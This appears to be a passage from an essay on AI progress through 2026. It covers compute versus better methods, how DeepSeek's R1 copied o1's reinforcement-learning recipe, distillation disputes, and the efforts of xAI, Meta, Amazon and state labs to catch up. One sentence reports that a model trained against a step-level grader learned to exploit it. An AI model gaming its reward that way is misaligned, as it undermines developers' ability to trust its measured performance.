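The acceleration could partly be an illusion. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement produced the graph's shape, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which shifts the scores, but that was in 2024 and can't explain a break in February 2026. A more worrying possibility is that the test consists entirely of OpenAI's code. If newer models trained on a larger share of code, their loss could have fallen faster on this test than on ordinary writing.

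If the acceleration is real, the most mundane explanation is a backlog of research improvements at OpenAI. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. When a new base model arrived around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated, and then trained larger models with compute it already had. The dates fit this account well. The break in the trend comes at about the time of that model, and the five or six months before the next big one leave enough time for a typical training run of three to four months.

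Larger runs alone probably can't account for the fall. When GPT-4.5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put its pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. That increase lowered loss by about 0.034. At the same rate, a further fall from 0.876 to 0.76 would take three or four more tenfold increases. The change in tokens may hide some of GPT-4.5's improvement. But even if the true gain was twice as large, reaching 0.76 would take about 50 times GPT-4.5's compute, which is more than OpenAI could plausibly have put into one run by 2026. Much of the fall must have come from better methods or better data.

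AI may have helped find those methods. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese report on Pachocki's post, describes a researcher whose key insight for GPT-6.2 Astra came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another researcher's idea worked only after Codex suggested a change. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents could complete 23 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and by October they could complete 46 percent.

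These dates make it unlikely that AI started the acceleration. The research behind a model that appeared in March was mostly done in 2024 and 2025, when agents were much weaker. Agents could have contributed a good deal to the autumn models. Pachocki expects the big effect to come later, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably begin as soon as 2027.

A similar dispute concerns Anthropic, whose models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much of this speedup was due to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress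 had also doubled in speed in 2024, and nobody credited coding agents with that increase.

For OpenAI, the backlog explains the timing best. Larger runs also contributed, and AI assistance probably became more important during the year. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. That chart would settle much of the argument by separating the effect of larger runs from that of better methods, but it wouldn't show whether people or machines had found those methods.

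### Compute and better methods

Kaplan wrote in the December post that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated their compute. 10²⁶ operations is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Aschenbrenner's trend would have led to more than 30 times GPT-4's compute over the same period. His forecast was about the largest runs in the industry, so Anthropic's figures don't refute it, but they show that a company could reach the frontier with far less compute.

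*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put many tests on a common scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next. The sixfold estimate is nearly twice the yearly factor that Aschenbrenner had assumed for algorithms.

Other measurements give much smaller numbers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that between 2019 and 2025 better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these made training about 44 times as efficient, a gain of slightly less than twofold a year. Their experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, relied on fairly easy tests, and left out post-training and everything the leading companies keep secret. They also think better model designs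 mattered mainly because they stopped very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure. The sixfold estimate is probably closer to what a frontier laboratory experiences, though neither rate is fixed.

The start-up Magic has tried to replace compute with better methods. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the loss of DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of roughly $500,000. Across three kinds of text and four rival models, the reduction in compute ranged from 15-fold to 127-fold. The results compare only the losses of base models, so they don't show that Magic could build a better finished product. They do show that the field still had much room for better methods, contrary to the view that it only had to scale up.

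Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories need it to find and test better methods. Patel and Han's point about very large runs also supports this, since some methods are worthless to a developer without many chips. The progress of the past six years therefore cannot be cleanly divided between compute and better methods.

The claim that AI needs "just scale" has held up as a description of the general approach. The best models still begin as large networks that predict text, as GPT-3 did, and no other approach has replaced this one. But the claim has been a poor guide to what a government should buy. If methods improve sixfold a year, a state whose researchers are one year behind needs six times the leader's compute to match it, and a state two years behind needs 36 times. More spending can make up for a one-year gap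 for a while, but can hardly make up for a two-year gap.

Such a state's best hope is that the methods spread. They are easier to move than a data centre because a researcher can take many of them to a new job. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki's limits would make it easier for methods to spread. Companies would keep discovering better methods that they were not allowed to use in larger models, and would accumulate unused discoveries that others could steal.

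## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1: how fast a new method was copied

Reasoning models show how quickly a method can spread between laboratories. OpenAI announced the first, o1, on 12 September 2024 and kept its training method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, and published R1's training method.

### How a reasoning model learns

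A developer starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the correct attempts. The reward depends only on the final answer and its format, and nobody shows the model how to reason.

The developer also has to decide how strongly to reinforce each attempt. DeepSeek used a formula called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares an attempt with the others at the same problem:

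Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r)/(standard deviation of all r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for one attempt and Aᵢ is the strength of the push towards it, or away from it if the number is negative. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes 16 attempts per problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Other results give these scores:

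| Correct attempts out of 16 | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a rare success on a hard problem most strongly. The model learns nothing from problems it always solves or always fails, so this kind of training only works if the model can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

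GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less compute than PPO, the usual algorithm. PPO requires a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt is going, and GRPO uses the group's average instead. In DeepSeek's own comparison, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO was probably not essential to the training.

DeepSeek first applied the method to its base model, V3, without giving it examples of good reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 rounds, each with 16 attempts at 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, as the model learned to check its work and try again.

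### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) to train the model's chain of thought, the text the model writes before answering. It also reported that scores rose steadily with more RL and with more time to think. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, and its charts of these gains had no numbers on the compute axis. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

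Rivals therefore had a working product and a strong hint, but no instructions. DeepSeek tried several methods, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of its paper that Nature published in September 2025. It had another model grade every step of the reasoning, but steps were hard to define and to check, and the model being trained learned to exploit the grader. It also tried tree search, which had worked for Go, but a text can continue in far more ways than a game. RL on two smaller general-purpose models produced no meaningful gains on the AIME. Simple RL worked once DeepSeek moved to larger models.

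R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3 with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied RL, trained the model on about 800,000 selected examples, and finished with another round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. The supplement compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | R1 |
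|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 759 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 49.9% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical programming) | 16.0% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 on tasks where a computer can easily check the answers, but lagged behind it in practical programming and factual knowledge. Memorised answers don't explain the result in mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after DeepSeek had trained R1, it solved 75 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for o1.

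DeepSeek may have been working on this method for longer than four months. GRPO comes from a paper published earlier in 2024. DeepSeek also tested RL on a small mathematical model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1, so that the model could not have learned from o1's reasoning. After RL, the model scored 22.3 percent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the conventionally tuned version. The supplement does not make clear whether DeepSeek ran this test before o1 came out. If it did, R1 was partly an independent discovery, and OpenAI's announcement mainly confirmed that the approach was worth a large training run.

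### What R1 cost

According to the supplement, R1 cost $294,000 to train, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That includes the training of R1-Zero but not of the base model, V3, which was much more expensive. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's RL run used 3.75 percent as much compute as V3's pretraining. This implies that pretraining took about 2.7 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at the same rent, which brings the total to about $5.6 million.

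Even this figure covers only the successful runs. It excludes salaries, the research behind V3, the failed approaches, and DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters. A government could not expect a new team to produce a model like R1 for $6 million. But a company that already had a model like V3 could add reasoning for about 5 percent more compute, which helps to explain why the method spread so fast.

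### An old method with a new effect

RL is decades old, and developers had already used it to fit chatbots to human preferences. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that RL is better suited to math problems with one right answer than to such subjective preferences. Researchers had also known since 2022 that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps. Neither o1 nor R1 depended on a new idea as distinct as attention had been.

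Before o1, however, no developer had publicly shown that RL on a large language model could produce such long, self-correcting reasoning and raise scores so much. DeepSeek's failures with smaller models suggest why this took so long. Anyone who had tried the same thing on the weaker models of 2021 would probably have seen little improvement and given up, whereas the transformer had shown its advantage in a cheap test within a day. Size was not the only factor, since Alibaba's small model, which already specialised in mathematics, also improved.

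OpenAI's achievement is best described as an experimental discovery made from known parts. Such a discovery requires a strong base model, spare compute, and researchers free to use it on something that may not work. A state can pay for the model and the compute, but the history of the Fifth Generation project suggests that states find it harder to give researchers that freedom.

### How gains from RL grow with compute

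Developers had scaling laws for pretraining by 2020 but had published nothing as reliable for RL when R1 came out. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours looking for one, almost three times as many as R1 took, and on newer chips. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. A model that starts at 20 percent, with a ceiling of 60 percent and B = 1, reaches 40 percent when C equals M, 50 percent when C is three times M, and 56 percent when C is nine times M.

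A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours closely predicted the second half. Most of the design choices the team tested affected only how fast the model approached its performance ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling. For example, using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent. Some methods that led in small runs fell behind in large ones, so a laboratory without much compute could easily pick the wrong one.

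*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found a simpler power law in mathematical tasks and used it to extrapolate from models with up to 32 billion parameters to one with 72 billion. Larger models learned more from the same compute. The two results are compatible if the models in that study were still well below their ceilings.

These curves make RL more of a known engineering job than it was in 2024. But each curve holds only for a given model, set of problems and method. A developer can use it to see that a method's gains are shrinking, but not to find a better method.

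Toby Ord thinks RL will soon become too expensive to scale up much further. In o1's charts, 100 times more thinking time raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more RL raised it from only about 33 to 66 percent. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) concludes that getting from 20 to 80 percent through RL alone would take 10,000 times more RL compute. The early gains added little to the cost of training because RL started at perhaps 1 percent of training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

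Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's estimate relies on a few points from charts with unlabelled axes. Better algorithms can also steepen the curve. The method Khatri and colleagues recommend improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1. The cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year, so long chains of thought do not stay expensive.

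Progress has not slowed in the way one might expect from Ord's argument. On Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. That pace is close to the 14 points a year that the best score has gained since o1. This doesn't refute Ord, because pretraining was also improving again by then.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) gives a better estimate of what post-training contributes. It compares 19 open-weight reasoning models and finds that, when their base models predicted text equally well, newer models gained 6.9 index points a year. That is about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models were improving. The 95 percent confidence interval for that share is 35 to 75 percent, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models.

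### How far followers lag in 2026

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, puts the gap at 8 points on the index. The lag was three months in October 2025. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models of all kinds were on average seven months behind American ones, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

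How many months a follower lags depends heavily on how the lag is counted. Developers release models in jumps, so a follower rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leader. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that an analyst can count from the leading model just above the follower, from the one just below, or from a smooth line through all the leading models. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. It was five months behind if counted from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly more in November 2025, and more than eight if counted from GPT-5, which scored slightly less in August 2025.

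The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, rejects the assumption that Chinese models remain safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cites an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That speed is worrying for security, but a five-month lag is normal by Epoch's measures.

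The gap may be growing again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, and US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' outputs.

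A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reports that Chinese officials defended the practice at talks in Chengdu that July, calling distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

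The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Distillation is widespread and fast. Reuters found that by November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had turned about 5,000 of o1's answers into training examples for an Alibaba model. Distillation also works well for small models. DeepSeek trained two models with 32 billion parameters each, one by RL alone and the other on R1's outputs. The first scored 47 percent on the AIME and the second 72.6 percent, much closer to R1's 79.8 percent.

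Distillation is a weak explanation for R1 itself. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, and R1-Zero learned from whether its own answers were correct. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them on purpose. These answers may have helped the base model, but they can hardly explain a rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during RL.

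The models of 2026 are harder to judge, because nobody has published how much of their training data came from American systems. Ivanov found that half of the progress in open-weight models came from outside pretraining, but that half includes both RL and distillation. The crackdown will be a better test. If Chinese models fall much further behind after losing access to American outputs, and chip supplies don't explain the change, the official in Washington was probably right.

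American developers and researchers also borrow from Chinese AI work. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. Khatri and colleagues, several of them at Meta, took the training objective in their recommended method and the fix for numerical precision from work by the Chinese company MiniMax.

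### What the leader gives away

R1 followed o1 much faster than the Soviet bomb followed the American one. DeepSeek needed no new industry to supply its materials, and it already had the base model (V3), the chips and the team. For a laboratory in that position, the frontier is a known target that it can match months later. A country without a base model like V3 would have had to build one first.

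Chinese researchers have since improved the method, not just copied it. But improving RL for language models is different from finding whatever comes after it, and how quickly DeepSeek followed OpenAI is no evidence about who will find the next method. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

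The wait could also get longer if a company found the next method and used it only inside its own laboratory, because followers would have neither a hint like OpenAI's announcement nor a product to distil.

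## xAI, Meta and state-backed laboratories: what money alone has bought

DeepSeek could copy o1 quickly because it already had a strong base model, chips and an experienced team. If the recipe is known, a newcomer that starts with little except money should also be able to reach the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI tried this from scratch in 2023, and Meta tried it in 2025 after its models had fallen behind. Amazon, China and Abu Dhabi have made smaller attempts.

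### xAI's data centre and its first models

Musk founded xAI with 11 other people, many of whom had worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Its data centre in Memphis, Colossus, opened in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It took 122 days to build, according to Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, an article sponsored by one of the suppliers. Training began 19 days after the first rack of machines arrived. xAI doubled the number of chips in another 92 days, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*.

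An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40 percent of that. At this rate, the first version of Colossus could do 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. By that measure, xAI has had enough chips for a frontier training run since its second year.

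xAI's early results were impressive, and at two years old the company had at least drawn level with the leading laboratories. In February 2025 Musk said the forthcoming Grok 3 outperformed everything released so far (Bloomberg, *Musk Says xAI's 'Scary Smart' Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks*, 2025), and it reached first place on Arena after its release. That July he called Grok 4 "the smartest AI in the world" (Fortune, 2025). Grok 4 scored 73 on the Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks, while the best OpenAI and Google models scored 70. It did not set a record on Epoch AI's capability index, so whether xAI ever led depends on the measure.

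xAI then fell behind. In August 2025 Musk promised that Grok 5 would be out by the end of the year and be "crushingly good", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Grok 4 Is Smarter Than GPT-5*. Grok 5 had not appeared by November 2026. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX, which released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. SpaceX said the new model beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not the largest and latest ones, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted.

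Grok 4.6 nearly closed the gap a month later, scoring 61 on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5 at 62, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). It tied with Opus 5 for first place on a separate index of agent tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). It was also much cheaper to use.

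Musk predicted that the next version, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models". By mid-September he rated it roughly level with Opus 5.0 and below Opus 5.1, and expected Grok 4.9 to match the best rivals and Grok 5 perhaps to pass them all, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). In October he confirmed that his own product Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5 for some of its work (Miranda, 2026, *Elon Musk dobla las manos y confirma que usará la IA*). On 10 November he admitted that the unreleased Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, but again predicted that Grok 5 could take the lead within months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

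xAI finished a giant data centre in four months but is almost a year late with Grok 5, the model meant to beat everyone else's. That is what one would expect if building data centres is a known target and passing the frontier is not. However, Musk is known for optimistic deadlines, so the delay is weaker evidence than the steady run of second-place results.

### Chips that a rival could use better

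SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, lost $2.5 billion and spent $7.7 billion on buildings and equipment, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in 虎嗅网's *SpaceX公布招股书，目标估值高达2万亿美元* (2026). The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, nearly half of what the AI business would spend annually on buildings and equipment at its first-quarter rate.

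SpaceX, which has the most famous data centre in the industry, rents a large part of its capacity to Anthropic, a competitor whose models it is trying to beat. If compute were the main difference between the two companies, SpaceX would have a strong reason to keep that capacity. The deal suggests that Anthropic could get more out of an extra chip than xAI's researchers could.

A more ordinary explanation is that Anthropic had many more paying customers and needed chips to serve them, while SpaceX was preparing to sell shares and wanted revenue. In October SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, driven by AI, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. SpaceX may have realized that it could make money renting out chips without being good at building frontier models.

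Another purchase seems to have helped Grok most in 2026. Grok 4.3 scored 38 on the August version of the index, and Grok 4.5 scored 56. SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 with Cursor, the maker of a popular AI coding tool, which it agreed to buy for $60 billion. Cursor had skilled engineers and detailed records of how programmers work with AI, which SpaceX couldn't get by buying chips. SpaceX may also have improved the model in other ways, so it's hard to say how much of the 18-point gain was due to Cursor.

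### Meta's second attempt

Meta had plenty of chips too. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2024 that the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, about as many as xAI had for Grok 3. Meta also had a large, respected research group, and its earlier Llama models had been the most popular open-weight models in the world.

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and was a disappointment. Meta advertised second place on the Arena ranking, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower. Meta also postponed the largest model in the family. xAI had reached the top of the same ranking in the same few months with roughly the same number of chips.

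Zuckerberg responded by spending on recruitment. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). It also recruited researchers from its rivals. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

About 15 months after the Scale deal, Meta was close to the front again. Muse Spark 1.3, its fourth Muse Spark model in five months, scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, behind only two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). Only Meta's partners could use it at the time. In October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56, between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Chen, *Meta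 Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026).

Two weeks later the index changed. In the new version (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Opus 5.5 again scored 58 and Astra rose to 57. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so no Meta model can have scored above 50. The weaker Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

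| Version of the index | Challenger | Score | Claude model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 61 | Opus 5 | 63 |
| Early October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| Late October 2026 | Muse Wonder | 44 | Opus 5.5 | 58 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because each version uses different tests.

Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task on the new index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points more for $1.27. Meta did much better with small models. Muse Ember scored 36, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, at a third of the cost. A Meta employee had told Axios in August that the company still felt behind the leading laboratories in both its models and how it developed them.

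### Scores on public and private tests

How close the challengers appear to the leader depends a lot on whether the test questions are public. Developers can train a model for a public benchmark deliberately, or accidentally if its questions leak into the training data. Partly for this reason, Artificial Analysis (2026) added more private tests to its index in September. Since late October, 60 percent of the index has relied on private questions or withheld answers. Under the new version, the gap between the leader and the best model from the open-weight developers grew from three points to 12.

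Amazon's Ergo is a good illustration. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model that Amazon has developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon (2026) published these results when it released the model on 1 December:

| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, programming) | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
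| Amazon's own programming tasks (private) | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
| Amazon's very long tasks (private) | 20.5 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 |

Amazon has overtaken the frontier in the first row but is 20 points behind it in the second. Amazon drew the private tasks from its own businesses, so any bias in them should favour Ergo, which makes the gap more believable.

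Training for the test is probably not the whole explanation, since Terminal-Bench Science is also public and Ergo does badly on it. The more consistent pattern is that challengers keep up on ordinary programming tasks, where many good models now get similar scores, but fall behind on long or scientific tasks, which matter most for using AI to do research.

Even so, Ergo beat GPT-5.5, one of the best models in the world in the spring of 2026, on all four tests. On this evidence, Amazon was at most about eight months behind OpenAI with its first serious open-weight model. That position would be very useful to a government that bought it.

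### WuDao 2.0 and Falcon

States have tried too, though never on this scale. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by China's science ministry and the city government, announced WuDao 2.0. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and news outlets around the world presented it as proof that China had taken the lead.

WuDao 2.0's parameter count was a poor measure of progress. The model was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a few parts of the network for each token, so it did far less computation per parameter than GPT-3. DeepMind showed the following year with Chinchilla that a smaller model trained on more text can beat a much larger one. The academy announced no training cost for WuDao 2.0, and few developers built anything on it.

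The people who worked on the project had more influence than the model. Tang Jie, who led it, also co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, later founded Moonshot. These companies now make two of the best families of open-weight models. Japan's Fifth Generation project also produced trained researchers and little else that anyone used, but the Beijing academy's researchers had at least practised the right method.

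Abu Dhabi followed the published recipe more carefully. In September 2023 its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. That is 19 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the ratio DeepMind had recommended. The institute rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips from Amazon and used about seven million chip-hours. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, the final training run would have cost $14 million to $28 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments.

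Abu Dhabi got the best open-weight model in the world for this money, but only briefly and by a small margin. Falcon took about four times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 and scored only slightly higher on the main leaderboard for open models. Its training compute, calculated with the formula 6ND, was 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier and was clearly better. The institute's next Falcon models were much smaller. K2 Think, a reasoning model that a university in Abu Dhabi released in 2025, was built on one of Alibaba's base models instead of a local one.

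Falcon does not show that states can't reach the frontier, because no government has yet put tens of billions of dollars a year into its own laboratory with that goal. Falcon's final run cost about as much as SpaceX's AI business spent on buildings and equipment every eight hours in early 2026. From late 2023, Abu Dhabi also needed American export licences for advanced chips, which made a larger successor harder to plan.

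### Why the money has not bought a lasting lead

A known recipe seems to work for a developer content to stay some months behind. Two companies with enough money came within two points of the leader on a respected index, and Amazon passed the previous generation of closed models, all without needing an idea that nobody else had.

xAI, Meta and the state-backed laboratories have not taken the lead and kept it. The obvious explanation is that they lack talent and tacit knowledge, and a lack of tacit knowledge also slowed the Soviet and British bomb projects. Anthropic's history supports this. People who had left OpenAI, including Kaplan, founded it in 2021, and it overtook Google and Meta with a small fraction of their money.

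But xAI and Meta also hired experienced people from the leading laboratories, whose knowledge may explain their progress. At xAI, however, about half of the founders had left by early 2026, before Grok's biggest improvement of the year. Either Cursor's engineers supplied the knowledge xAI lost, or the founders' knowledge mattered less than their reputations suggest.

Unpublished methods could explain the same facts. A researcher hired from Anthropic brings good judgement about which experiments to run, but also remembers which ones worked. Laboratories copied reasoning models soon after the method was published, which suggests that secrets matter a good deal. Nobody outside these companies can say how much of the remaining gap would disappear if Anthropic published everything it knew.

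Another possible explanation for the lag is that the challengers started late. OpenAI is eight years older than xAI, and Meta's reorganised group has existed for about a year and a half. If the lag keeps shrinking, the late start may turn out to explain most of it. The scores so far don't settle this, because the index keeps changing. They may also understate the lag, because, as Axios points out, the leading laboratories had stronger models in reserve, including some they considered too sensitive to release.

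Both companies could also buy American chips without a licence and recruit from rivals in the same few cities, advantages that most governments lack. A state trying to repeat their efforts from abroad would probably finish further behind.

Finally, nobody has tested whether enough money could buy the lead, because the leaders are rich too. If methods improve sixfold a year, a laboratory that is six months behind needs about 2.4 times the leader's compute to catch up. xAI may have been able to manage that in early 2025, when Colossus was new and Anthropic was much smaller, but it would be far harder now. Anthropic's computing bill could reach $750 billion in the coming years, according to Parekh, although much of that will go on serving customers. A rival spending 2.4 times as much would need $1.8 trillion, which only a few governments could consider.

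## The ARC-AGI tests and the case that a breakthrough is still missing

xAI and Meta spent heavily to catch up with developers further along the same path. Several of the field's best-known researchers think the path itself stops short of AGI, in which case the leaders lack a necessary idea just as much as the challengers do. In 2019 one of these sceptics, the French researcher François Chollet, designed puzzles to expose what the models were missing. Models have now solved nearly all of them, and two later sets as well.

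### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper, co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, whereas a research project may find nothing. But he also said pretraining would run out of data, and he doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

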